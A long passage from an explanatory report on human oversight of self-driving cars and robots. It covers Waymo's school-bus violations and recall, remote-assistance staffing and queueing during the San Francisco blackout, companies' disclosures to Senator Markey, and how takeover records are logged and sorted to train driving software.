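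The software had made the right choice before it asked for help, and the human answer reversed it. The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No". The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the agent lacked a US driver's license or saw an outdated picture because of latency. Neither explanation seems likely, since the Waymo staff without US licenses work overseas and this agent was in Michigan. A delay of a fraction of a second would make little difference to the picture of a stopped bus with its stop arms out.

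The lights may have been harder to interpret than the question implied. A strobing light is dark for part of each cycle, so an agent who glances at a single frame could think it is off. According to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), Waymo and the school district planned tests with buses to better understand their lighting patterns. Other drivers were passing the bus, which may also have led the agent to think its signals were off. The agent could have rewound the video, but would have needed a reason to look again.

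Another possibility is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), in which students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that was usually reliable but missed a few events. These students responded correctly to only 59% of the missed events, while students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of them.

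Waymo's remote agents have reason to trust the software in this way. The company told Markey that its cars ask for help even when they can confidently proceed. An agent whose answers usually go unused may come to treat them as a formality. That would explain a careless "No", but nobody has published evidence that this happened in Austin.

### The recall and the repeat incidents

Most of the earlier violations that Waymo has explained had a different cause, one that didn't require a remote assistant to make a mistake. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces them to software that the company finished in August 2025 and deployed widely in mid-September. The ADS already had rules for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The new release changed how it predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, the ADS sometimes classified a car that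 had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to clear the way.

Waymo identified the problem in October, updated the software in all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17, and issued the formal recall on December 10. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

But the violations continued. On November 24, NHTSA wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district had asked Waymo to stop operating while students were traveling to and from school, and Waymo refused. By late January, the district had counted 23 incidents (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Another Waymo passed a bus on March 25, and the NTSB added the incident to its investigation (Talk1370, 2026, *NTSB investigating another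 event involving a Waymo vehicle*).

The August release does not easily explain all the violations before the recall either. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools recorded nine violations since May 2025, which suggests that some came before that release. NHTSA had opened its inquiry after a violation in Atlanta on September 22. According to NHTSA (2025), a Waymo car approached the stopped bus from a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front of the bus and down the street past its left side.

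In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 cars and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. NHTSA probably knows of incidents beyond those in Austin's public count, since most of Austin's came before the update. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behavior and received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but school was out for the summer for part of that time, and a citation requires a camera or a witness.

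Waymo also maintains that its cars behave better around school buses than people do. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, points to thousands of safe encounters a week and to more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, a veteran self-driving safety engineer, estimates that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, though he calls this a back-of-the-envelope estimate. Settling the disagreement would require counting how often each group meets a stopped school bus in Austin, and Waymo gives only a national total for its own cars.

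Koopman suggests that Waymo could have put safety drivers back in its cars. For this problem, they would avoid much of the difficulty with rare events. A safety driver who works only during school bus hours would meet the hazard far more often than once in 400 hours, and would know exactly what to look for.

### Cameras, breaks and second opinions

A camera that tracks the driver's eyes can detect a glance at a phone within seconds. The best evidence for cameras comes from Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski's study of drivers at two trucking companies, *Use of a Video Monitoring Approach to Reduce At-Risk Driving Behaviors in Commercial Vehicle Operations* (2011). After managers began to coach drivers using the recordings, the rate of risky events fell by 37% at one company and 52% at the other. The coaching seems essential, since Uber's camera in Tempe recorded everything but didn't change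 the driver's behavior. Eye tracking is also limited, because it would have rated the drivers who stared at the obstacle in the test-track experiment as attentive.

Remote centers can also monitor their staff. Tesla told Markey that its software detects inattentive operators, and May Mobility records its agents' screens and keeps phones out of their reach. Neither company has published results.

Good laboratory evidence supports shorter periods of watching. When Mackworth let volunteers alternate half an hour of watching the clock with half an hour off, their performance held up. The companies' letters to Markey, including Interiano's for Aurora, describe longer stretches of work.

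| Company | Remote assistance shift | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night | Lunch and additional breaks of unstated length |
| May Mobility | 7 hours 45 minutes | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, and a 30-minute lunch |
| Tesla | About 7.5 hours of active work | Two of 15 minutes, and a 30-minute lunch |

Tesla's breaks divide the day into four stretches that average nearly two hours. Long stretches are less of a problem for staff who answer requests than for someone who must watch a road continuously, because the requests give the staff something to do. They still get tired, though, and a 12-hour night shift seems hard to defend for work that depends on judgment. Aurora does offer time off for fatigue and forbids retaliation against employees who report it.

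A second observer might have helped in Tempe, but a second person does not reliably catch errors. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues repeated their cockpit experiment with two-person crews in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), and the crews missed about as much as people working alone. Each person may assume that the other is checking. If two people instead answer separately, each is wrong 2% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong only once in 2,500 requests. But the same dark frame or misleading traffic can fool them both, so the actual rate is probably higher.

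Waymo could reserve the second opinion for answers that would send a car past a possible hazard. In Austin, a "Yes" would have kept the car where it was, so only a "No" would have gone to another agent, who would not have seen the first answer. The check would keep a car behind a bus for a few more seconds.

### Planted tests and better questions

Weapons are rare in airport baggage, so screening software inserts images of them into X-ray pictures of ordinary bags and then tells the screener whether they caught the fake. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short practice sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. This supports using planted tests, though searching still pictures is only roughly similar to watching traffic.

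Remote assistance suits this method well because a company can slip recorded requests with known answers into an agent's queue without involving a moving car. If an agent answers 100 requests a shift and two of them are tests, ten shifts produce only 20 test answers, too few to tell an agent who errs 2% of the time from one who errs 5% of the time. For a team of 50, ten shifts produce 1,000 test answers, enough to show whether the team has a problem with, say, flashing lights. Tesla and May Mobility already review real sessions, but a reviewer first has to work out the right answer.

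Planting hazards for safety drivers is riskier, because a sudden stop for an imaginary pedestrian can cause a collision. These drills are better done on a closed track. They would also give safety drivers the practice that Bainbridge worried they would lose.

The simplest remedy may be to change the question. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, so a "No" may mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals are off. Survey designers have long avoided such questions for this reason. The ADS could instead ask separately whether the vehicle is a school bus, whether any red light has flashed in the past ten seconds, and whether a stop arm is out. An agent who had to answer the last two would have reason to rewind the video. Nobody has published a trial of this with remote assistants, although it would be easy to run on recorded scenes.

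The way companies measure their staff can discourage careful answers. Motional judges its agents partly by how long they take to connect and resolve a request. Speed is useful when a car is blocking traffic, but agents with a time target have less reason to double-check their answers. Scoring accuracy on planted requests alongside speed would at least show the tradeoff between the two.

### Who takes the blame

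An Arizona prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber over Herzberg's death. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the technology and the company behind it. That person often has little control over how the system behaves. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where official accounts stressed the operators' mistakes although the control room had given them confusing information.

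News coverage of the Austin case followed this pattern too. School Bus Fleet said in a headline that the NTSB had determined human error led to the violation. The board had reported the agent's wrong answer but had not determined the probable cause, and it still had to examine why the ADS asked that question and acted on the reply. When the board opened the investigation in January 2026, it expected the work to take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News.

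Elish's argument does not excuse Vasquez. Watching a television show is a choice, unlike the gradual loss of attention that Mackworth measured, and Uber's rules prohibited using a phone while driving. A watcher who could never be at fault would also have less reason to watch. Blaming the operator doesn't have to excuse the company, since a court can hold both responsible for the same death. But in Tempe, prosecutors charged only Vasquez. Uber chose to rely on one person's attention at night, and it had a camera that could have shown how often that attention failed.

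The case against the Austin agent is much weaker. As far as anyone has shown, the agent looked at an ambiguous picture and honestly gave the wrong answer to a badly worded question. Waymo immediately decertifies agents who make mistakes. This takes a person who may repeat the error off live work, but it may also discourage agents from reporting errors that nobody else has noticed. If Waymo only replaced the agent, the next one would face the same badly worded question. Aurora's approach seems more likely to uncover the cause. Interiano writes that the company investigates how a user error happened and may change its tools or procedures in response. Koopman likewise argues that preventing another incident matters more than assigning blame.

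## Deciding how many machines one person can cover

Even a careful agent is of little use if a car has to wait ten minutes for help. But companies want small remote teams, because a robotaxi with its own full-time helper would save little money over a taxi with a driver. How small the team can be depends on how often the machines need help, how long each contact takes, and whether many machines need help at once.

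### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can run the fan-out. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, relate it to two times that anyone can measure:

FO = AT / IT

Activity time (AT) is the average time from one moment when a machine needs attention to the next. Interaction time (IT) is how long each contact takes. If a robot needs a person for one minute every ten minutes, one person can cover ten robots. Some versions of the formula instead use neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably with nobody attending to it. These versions add one to the ratio of neglect time to interaction time, so nine minutes alone and one minute of attention still give ten robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, treat neglect time as a measure of autonomy.

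The interaction time includes the time the person spends working out what is going on. In *FleetScape* (2026), a study of pilots who supervise several drones, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Half of the interactions were take-offs, which took five seconds. The others took about 38 seconds if the pilot flew the drone by hand and 51 seconds if the pilot changed its route. With these times, the formula gives 9 to 12 drones per pilot.

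That result assumes that each drone needs attention just as the pilot finishes with the last one, so *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* treats fan-out as an upper bound. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood's volunteers, who directed simulated robots in a search, gained little from having more than about eight robots. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a dissertation, finds the older formulas too optimistic, partly because neglect time reflects both the robot's ability and the person's habits. For example, a robot looks less capable than it is if a nervous attendant checks it every two minutes.

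*Reverse to Advance* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to robot arms that learn with occasional human help. An arm that handled test tubes ran for 1,365 seconds and needed a person for 42 of them, so ten such arms would take 31% of one operator's time. Ten arms doing an easier task with disks would take 8.5%. The researchers measured one arm at a time and warn that these averages put no limit on how many arms might need help at once.

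### What happens when requests triple

Waymo said in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. It does not publish how often its cars send requests for help. As an illustration, if each car sent two requests an hour and each request took an agent 30 seconds, one agent could cover 60 cars, and the fleet would keep 50 agents fully busy.

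| | Ordinary hour | Three times the requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests arriving | 6,000 | 18,000 |
| Requests that 70 agents can answer | 8,400 | 8,400 |
| Agents' worth of work | 50 | 150 |
| Growth of the queue | None | 9,600 per hour |

The 20 spare agents are useful even in an ordinary hour because they handle requests that happen to arrive close together. If requests arrive at random and their lengths vary as standard queueing models assume, only about one in 200 has to wait, and then for a second or two. The team can keep up until requests rise by 40%. Beyond that, the queue keeps growing no matter how efficiently the team works.

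The queue can't grow by 9,600 an hour for long, though, because a waiting car doesn't send more requests. If every request stops the car, the queue levels off when about 1,600 cars are standing still, each for 11 minutes at a time, and only 1,400 are driving.

The assumed rate may well be too high. At Waymo's weekly mileage, 6,000 requests an hour would mean one every four miles. The cars also resolve most of their questions before an agent answers, so the average request may take much less than 30 seconds of an agent's time. A lower rate would give Waymo more slack on ordinary days, but it would not protect the company from a day when hundreds of cars meet the same problem.

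A company can also reduce the demand. Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its staff are and, if necessary, will take robotaxis out of service, call in more people or move sessions to another center. Taking cars out of service works best before a queue forms, while the cars can still drive themselves off the road.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment. The checks had worked in smaller outages.

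Waymo (2026) gave the fullest account in a filing to California's utilities regulator. It reported that some traffic lights had failed by noon and that its cars coped for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for help rose far above their usual volume and the answers slowed. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were, some of them at intersections. Waymo suspended its rides at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the other cars.

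KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) counted each stop as a separate car and reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice the number of cars there. Waymo points out that the total also includes stops for ordinary congestion, but it has not published how many cars were waiting for an agent, or for how long. Those figures would show how badly the team fell behind.

The 829 cars were only about a quarter of the fleet. On the assumed figures, if the other cars kept sending requests at their usual rate, the 829 would have used up all the spare capacity once each sent five requests an hour. A car that meets a dark traffic light every few minutes could easily send that many. Since agents take requests from a common pool, a surge in one city can also slow answers in others.

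SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, against six on the previous Saturday. One stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold; one of them was on the line for 53 minutes. The calls averaged five minutes, so a blocked street can take up far more of the company's staff time than answering the question that led to it. Most of the incident reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its rides, because suspending rides did not move the cars already stuck.

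Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, says that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark lights. SFCTA (2026), the county transportation authority, says that Waymo has also begun to rank operational problems by priority. Waymo told the city it had improved its staffing for surges, but would not say how many people it had added.

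The regional setting seems the most useful of these changes. Hundreds of cars were sending in nearly the same request, and one person can now answer it for all of them. But a mistaken setting would also affect all of them. The setting doesn't help in an earthquake or a flood, when each car may need a different answer.

In an interview with Fortune (2025), Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's own timeline supports him, since the lights began to fail five hours before the requests surged. But how the software behaved while waiting for help also mattered. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a Level 4 car must either keep moving safely or reach a minimal risk condition while it waits. If a car stops in an intersection instead of pulling over before it asks for help, a late answer delays other traffic as well as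 its passenger.

San Diego's transit agency cited the outage when it protested Waymo's expansion. In the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the commission's staff ruled that safe operation on the road was another agency's responsibility. The staff asked Waymo how it would protect riders during disruptions, and approved the expansion in August.

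The next large outage will probably involve many more cars. Waymo reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Claims Journal, *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports*, 2026). With a fleet that size, a similar power cut could affect about 5,500 cars instead of 829. At February's ratio of agents to cars, Waymo would need about 470 agents on duty. To manage with 70, it would have to cut requests per car by 85%.

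### Comparing the ratios that companies disclose

Few operators publish a ratio, and they don't all count the same thing.

| Operator | Machines per person | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, robotaxis | 43 per agent on duty | February 2026 |
| Pony.ai, robotaxis in China | 30 (a target for the end of the year) | 2025 |
| Plus One Robotics, warehouse picking arms | Up to 50 (advertised) | Early 2020s |
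| Kiwibot, delivery robots | Up to 3 | 2019 |
| Cruise, robotaxis | 15 to 20 | 2023 (service since closed) |

Waymo could accurately report several ratios of cars to people, depending on which cars and people it counts. Dividing its 3,000 cars by the 70 agents on duty gives 43 cars per agent, the figure a company will prefer if it wants to look highly automated. Keeping those 70 seats filled around the clock takes nearly 300 people working 40 hours a week, which gives ten cars per person, the figure a critic will prefer. Both ratios include the many cars that are parked or charging at any moment. Four million miles a week at an assumed average of 15 mph means about 1,600 cars are moving at a time, or 23 per agent on duty.

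Cruise's figures are out of date but unusually complete. In November 2023 the company told CNBC that its cars contacted remote staff every four to five miles and spent about 3% of the time in these sessions. An agent with no idle time could have covered 33 cars, according to the fan-out formula. Cruise gave each agent about half that many, which left room for busy periods.

The type of work explains much of the remaining difference. Kiwibot's workers guided robots along sidewalks and had to give them frequent directions. A warehouse arm that can't identify a package needs a person to click once on a picture, and a late click delays only that package. Chinese transport guidelines from 2023 call for at least one remote safety officer for every three driverless taxis, a far more cautious ratio than Pony.ai's target.

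Fleet size also affects how many cars one person can cover. On the assumptions above, 60 cars create enough work to keep one agent busy full time. With two agents on duty, about a third of the cars' requests would have to wait, even though each agent would be idle half the time. A small operator therefore needs more people per car than Waymo to give the same service, so having fewer cars per person doesn't prove that its software is worse.

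### Why nobody will say how often the cars ask

When Markey asked, all seven companies refused to say how often remote sessions occur, per mile or per trip, or how often the human's input changes the car's plan.

The companies give different reasons in their letters for withholding the rate. Waymo calls the figures trade secrets that would show competitors how its engineering is progressing. It also argues that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of performance, because the cars resolve most of them alone. May Mobility writes that its rate keeps changing and that companies count sessions differently, so a comparison could mislead. Nuro cites security, privacy and proprietary information. Tesla left the question out of its reply and cited trade secrets. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies. Motional and Zoox gave neither a rate nor a specific reason.

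The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey replies that the public can't judge claims about autonomy without knowing how much human help the cars need. It is most critical of Tesla, whose remote staff can also drive the cars. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argues that the power cut shows a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

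The trade-secret argument looks weaker after Waymo's disclosure about San Francisco. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes a January 9 hearing at which Waymo's representative refused to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later the company voluntarily published the number of stops, while reserving the right to withhold such data in future. It is hard to see what a competitor gained from that number. Waymo's letter to Markey also lists operator-to-vehicle ratios as trade secrets, although it includes both numbers needed to calculate one.

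May Mobility's objection deserves more weight. A car that asks a question while it keeps driving and a car that blocks an intersection until someone answers each count as one request. Publishing a rate could also reward a company for making its cars guess instead of asking. Regulators could avoid this by collecting data on how long cars sit still waiting for an answer, especially in the worst hour of the month. California already requires companies to report stops of two minutes or more in which a car can't proceed without help. SFMTA wants the number, duration and location of these stops made public so that cities can plan for emergencies. Waymo cautions that only an expert review of each stop can establish whether the car needed help.

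### Where the remote staff work

| Company | Location | License | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | US, with five years of driving history | Courses, shadowing and supervised practice |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | US | Multi-day boot camp, simulations, then live vehicles |
| Motional | Las Vegas | US, except for a few staff with disabilities | About 60 days |
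| Nuro | United States | US | Structured program of unstated length |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | US, held for three years | Classroom, driving and simulated cases |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | US or Philippine | Certification for each type of request, repeated every six months |
| Zoox | United States | Valid driver's license | Follows California's rules for remote staff |

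About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, through contractors that Waymo supervises. The time difference is convenient, since 5 p.m. that Saturday in San Francisco was 9 a.m. Sunday in Manila. At the city's hearing in March, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify depending on people so far away in an emergency. Jain answered that their location played no part in the failure. He is probably right about the length of the queue, because an agent in Manila can answer about as many requests an hour as one in Michigan.

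The stronger objection, from Markey's office, is that a foreign license does not show knowledge of US traffic rules. Waymo trains its overseas agents in local rules and tests them before they handle live requests, but it does not publish the results. A US license does not guarantee this knowledge either, since the wrong answer about the Austin school bus came from an agent in Michigan. Testing every agent on recorded scenes from the cities they serve would check this knowledge more directly than a license from either country.

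Certification also limits which cases each Waymo agent can take. Only a senior group in the United States deals with collisions and the police. In a citywide emergency, when such cases multiply, at least half of the 70 agents can't take them.

None of the seven companies told Markey what it pays. Interiano says only that Aurora's specialists are eligible for an annual bonus and company shares. The San Francisco Chronicle reported in 2019 that Kiwibot's workers in Colombia earned less than $2 an hour, which was above the local minimum wage. Lower wages abroad make it cheaper to keep spare agents on duty for a surge, but Waymo has not said whether it uses the savings for that.

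## Recording interventions so that a model can learn from them

To train on an intervention, developers need to know what the machine was about to do, what the person did instead, and how it turned out. A log with only the time and place of each takeover is enough to count takeovers, but not to train the software.

### What a useful record contains

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents a public collection of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using Level 2 driver assistance. Each clip runs from ten seconds before the automation switched off to ten seconds after. It combines video of the road with up to 100 readings a second of the car's speed, steering and pedals, the software's planned acceleration, and the distance to the car ahead. A company that doesn't want to store whole trips can keep the latest seconds in temporary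 memory and save them only when someone steps in.

The invented entry below shows a safety driver braking for a cyclist. Times count from the moment automated driving switched off.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scene | Dry city street in daylight. At −2.0 s a cyclist 26 m ahead, riding at 5 m/s, moves out to pass a parked van |
| Machine's plan | At −0.3 s: hold 25 mph, expecting the cyclist to move back in |
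| What the car did | Held 25 mph until 0 s, then braked at 4 m/s² |
| Who had control | ADS until −0.3 s, ADS and driver together until 0 s, then the driver |
| Trigger | Brake pedal, first touched at −0.3 s |
| Driver's reason | Voice note: "It wasn't slowing for the bike" |
| Outcome | No contact. Closest gap 8.8 m, at +1.5 s |
| Versions and codes | Software release, map version, random code for the driver |
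| Category | Blank until someone reviews the clip |

The control row needs more than one switch-over time. In 65.6% of Wang and Zhou's takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the automation switched off. If a developer attributes everything before the switch-off to the software, the driver's first touch of the brake looks like a good decision by the policy.

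A record of the machine's plan helps engineers distinguish faults that produce the same behavior. A car that never detected the cyclist and a car that expected the cyclist to move back in would both have held 25 mph, but engineers would fix them differently.

The record also has to continue after the takeover, because the danger often peaks later. Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, which is the gap to the car ahead divided by the speed at which that gap is closing. In 2,031 takeovers the gap was still closing when the automation switched off, and in 78.5% of those the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds afterward than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off, on average.

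The seconds before the takeover matter even more for training. In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt takeovers from robotaxi tests in Beijing and Guangzhou in a simulator and trained a policy on them. When each scene began at the moment of the takeover, the policy barely improved, because the mistake had already happened. In the cyclist entry, the useful starting point is −2.0 seconds.

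But those earlier seconds contain no human action to copy. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, instead label the last second before each takeover with an instruction in words that fits its cause, such as a warning to stop at once to avoid a collision. The causes were easier to get than a human driver's reasons would be, because the "expert" was a rule-based program in a simulator, which always has a known reason for taking over.

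The record of a remote answer needs extra fields: the exact question, the frames the agent looked at, the answer, how long it took, and whether the ADS followed it. With the frames, a reviewer in the Austin school bus case could check whether the agent had looked at the bus's flashing lights when they were momentarily off.

A robot's log needs to record contact as well as movement. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot may have had an old estimate of the cup's position, chosen a bad grip or moved too late. A log entry of "missed grasp" could describe any of these failures, so engineers also need the commands, joint positions and any touch-sensor readings.

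### Sorting the interventions

People take over for many reasons, some of which are unrelated to bad driving by the machine. The same press of the brake could belong in any of five categories. A count of disengagements doesn't separate these reasons, so it is a poor measure of safety and even worse as training data.

| Category | What happened with the cyclist | Sensible use |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | The car would have hit the cyclist | Train on the scene and test it again |
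| Precautionary | The car would have braked in time, but late | Teach the car to slow down earlier |
| Comfort | The car was safe but about to brake unpleasantly hard | Adjust the driving style |
| Navigation | The driver wanted to stop at a shop | Correct the destination, leave the driving alone |
| Mistaken | The car was already slowing, and the driver hadn't noticed | Keep it out of the training data |

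The operator knows best why they intervened and can report it at once. Tesla asks customers for their reason when they take over from Full Self-Driving (FSD), its Level 2 system. According to Electrek, the company changed the prompt in late April 2026 so that it stays on the screen until the driver chooses "Preference", "Discomfort", "Navigation" or "Critical", or records a voice note. Before that, it disappeared after a few seconds if ignored. Wheelfront reports that Tesla shrank the menu after complaints, but still gave drivers no option to say that nothing was wrong.

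Forcing drivers to answer a prompt produces more answers, but less reliable ones. On an owners' forum, a driver called AWDMK4 writes that most of his takeovers are for convenience, such as pulling into his garage, and that he usually taps "Critical" or double-taps to clear the prompt. He is only one driver, but if others do the same, many takeovers labeled "Critical" will be routine. Tesla could easily add a "No problem" button, which would make the other answers more believable.

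A reviewer who watches the clip afterward doesn't have to hurry. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) used video to sort the moments when a safety driver had to correct a remote driver. Its categories include braking too late for a sign, missing a light that had turned red, and drifting out of the lane to the left or right. These categories describe the error instead of the motive, which is more useful to an engineer fixing it.

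Wang and Zhou used simple rules to flag turns, lane changes and stops at lights, and reviewers then checked the video and signals. They kept 6,206 takeovers, or 38%, in which the driver was simply staying in lane or following another car. In most of the rest, the driver was about to do something the assistance system wasn't built for, or the reason was unclear. Playing all 16,446 clips once would take 91 hours. That is feasible for a research group, but reviewing every clip from a fleet of millions of cars would not be.

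Zhou and colleagues therefore used a model to do the sorting. It learns from the policy's past driving how other road users usually move, and predicts where each of them could be one second later. If a pedestrian ends up somewhere the model rated as almost impossible, the software marks that moment as when the reason for the takeover began. If no road user moved unexpectedly, it discards the takeover as casual. It correctly discarded 92.5% of 2,400 frames from ordinary driving, which stood in for casual takeovers, and 94.7% of 600 frames in which the fault lay outside the driving policy. Ignoring everything more than 20 meters away raised the 92.5% to 99.7%.

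These rates cover only takeovers that the model should discard. The method also assumes that failures come from other people's unusual behavior. If a self-driving car ran a red light while everyone around it drove normally, the model would find nothing surprising and discard the takeover. To limit the reviewing work, a model could sort the easy cases and people could review anything near a traffic signal, a pedestrian or a hard stop.

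### Asking what would have happened

Whether a takeover was necessary or precautionary depends on what would have happened if the person had not stepped in. Engineers estimate this with counterfactual simulation. They start the simulator from the recorded positions and speeds, leave the same software in control at the moment the person took over, and run the scene forward for several seconds. Then they check for a collision or measure how close the car came to one.

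In the cyclist example, suppose the software would have started braking 0.8 seconds after the driver did, and just as hard. The gap was 13.6 meters at the takeover. It would have shrunk by 4.9 meters before the software braked and by another 4.8 while the car slowed to the cyclist's speed. That would have left 3.9 meters, so the takeover was precautionary.

That verdict depends on what the simulated cyclist does. If the cyclist slows to 3 m/s while passing the van, the car closes 6.5 meters before it brakes and then needs another 8.4, which is 1.3 more than it has left. That makes the same takeover necessary. Engineers can therefore run the scene many times, varying the cyclist's behavior slightly, and record how often the car hits the cyclist.

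According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), when a simulation reveals poor behavior, the company's engineers use the scene to develop and test a software change. Waymo also adds up the results to measure safety. Over 6.1 million miles in Arizona, it counted 47 contacts with other road users or objects, 29 of which happened only in simulation, after a human driver had taken over. Those 29 depend on Waymo's assumptions about what people would have done next, and the company says its models of human behavior still need refinement.

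The simplest assumption is that everyone else moves exactly as they did in the recording. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) keeps the other vehicle on its set path. This preserves the behavior that caused the problem, but a recorded driver can't react when the simulated car does something new. Simulated drivers who can react may never make the dangerous move. Zhou and colleagues switch between the two. In some practice runs they replay the recording up to the surprising move, and in others they let the other road user react.

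Each recording of real driving contains only one outcome, so researchers can't use it to check a prediction of what would have happened if the car had acted differently. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) instead runs the same simulated world three times. In one run the car drives as it originally did, in another it takes a different action while everything else repeats, and in the last the hazard never occurs. Researchers can then check a model's prediction against the second run, which provides the correct answer. The test reveals bad predictions, but a model that passes it could still be wrong about real cyclists.

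### What companies say they do with the data

Motional says its remote sessions build a database that it can share across the fleet, and that it also runs simulated practice scenarios with its cars and remote agents. It gives no comparison between software trained with these sessions and software trained without them.

Tesla has the largest supply of takeovers, because its customers do the supervising. The best-documented account of its data collection is a 2021 conference talk by Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI. Karpathy described 221 rules for picking useful clips out of customers' driving, such as clips where the radar and the cameras disagreed. Engineers labeled the clips, retrained the software and ran it in the background in customers' cars to find its next mistakes, and repeated this cycle seven times. The resulting software judged the distance and speed of other vehicles better,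 but this did not show that copying drivers' corrections improves driving.

The menu has influenced Tesla's plans more visibly. Basenor's *FSD Intervention Data*, a blog post from a seller of car accessories, reports that by June 2026 parking at the destination had become the most common reason for taking over. Elon Musk acknowledged the finding and said that future versions would remember where owners like to park. None of the four options in April's menu covers parking, so the finding presumably relies on voice notes, the cars' locations or a later menu. Using complaints to decide what to build next is sensible, ordinary product research, but Tesla has not published a test of whether training on the answers reduces takeovers.

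### Signals people give without pressing anything

A person often reacts before intervening, or reacts and then decides not to intervene. Takeover logs don't record these reactions. Researchers have tried to capture them with cameras and body sensors, partly to get more data and partly to spare people from explaining themselves.

A foot moving over the brake is the most direct of these signals, since it suggests that the driver has begun to doubt the car. A pedal sensor registers only a press, so the company needs a camera in the footwell to record the movement. The signal is also ambiguous, because a cautious safety driver may hover over the brake for the whole trip, and then the foot's position doesn't show when the driver doubted the car.

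Gaze shows which part of the scene a person considers important. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) describes several ways to use it. Developers can penalize a policy for focusing on a different part of the image, blank out the parts people ignored, or train the policy to predict the person's gaze along with the controls. In *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a robot policy that learned from human gaze consistently outperformed the same policy trained without it on a set of simulated tasks. Gaze doesn't reveal what the person thought, though, as the test-track crashes showed.

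#### Pulse as a reward

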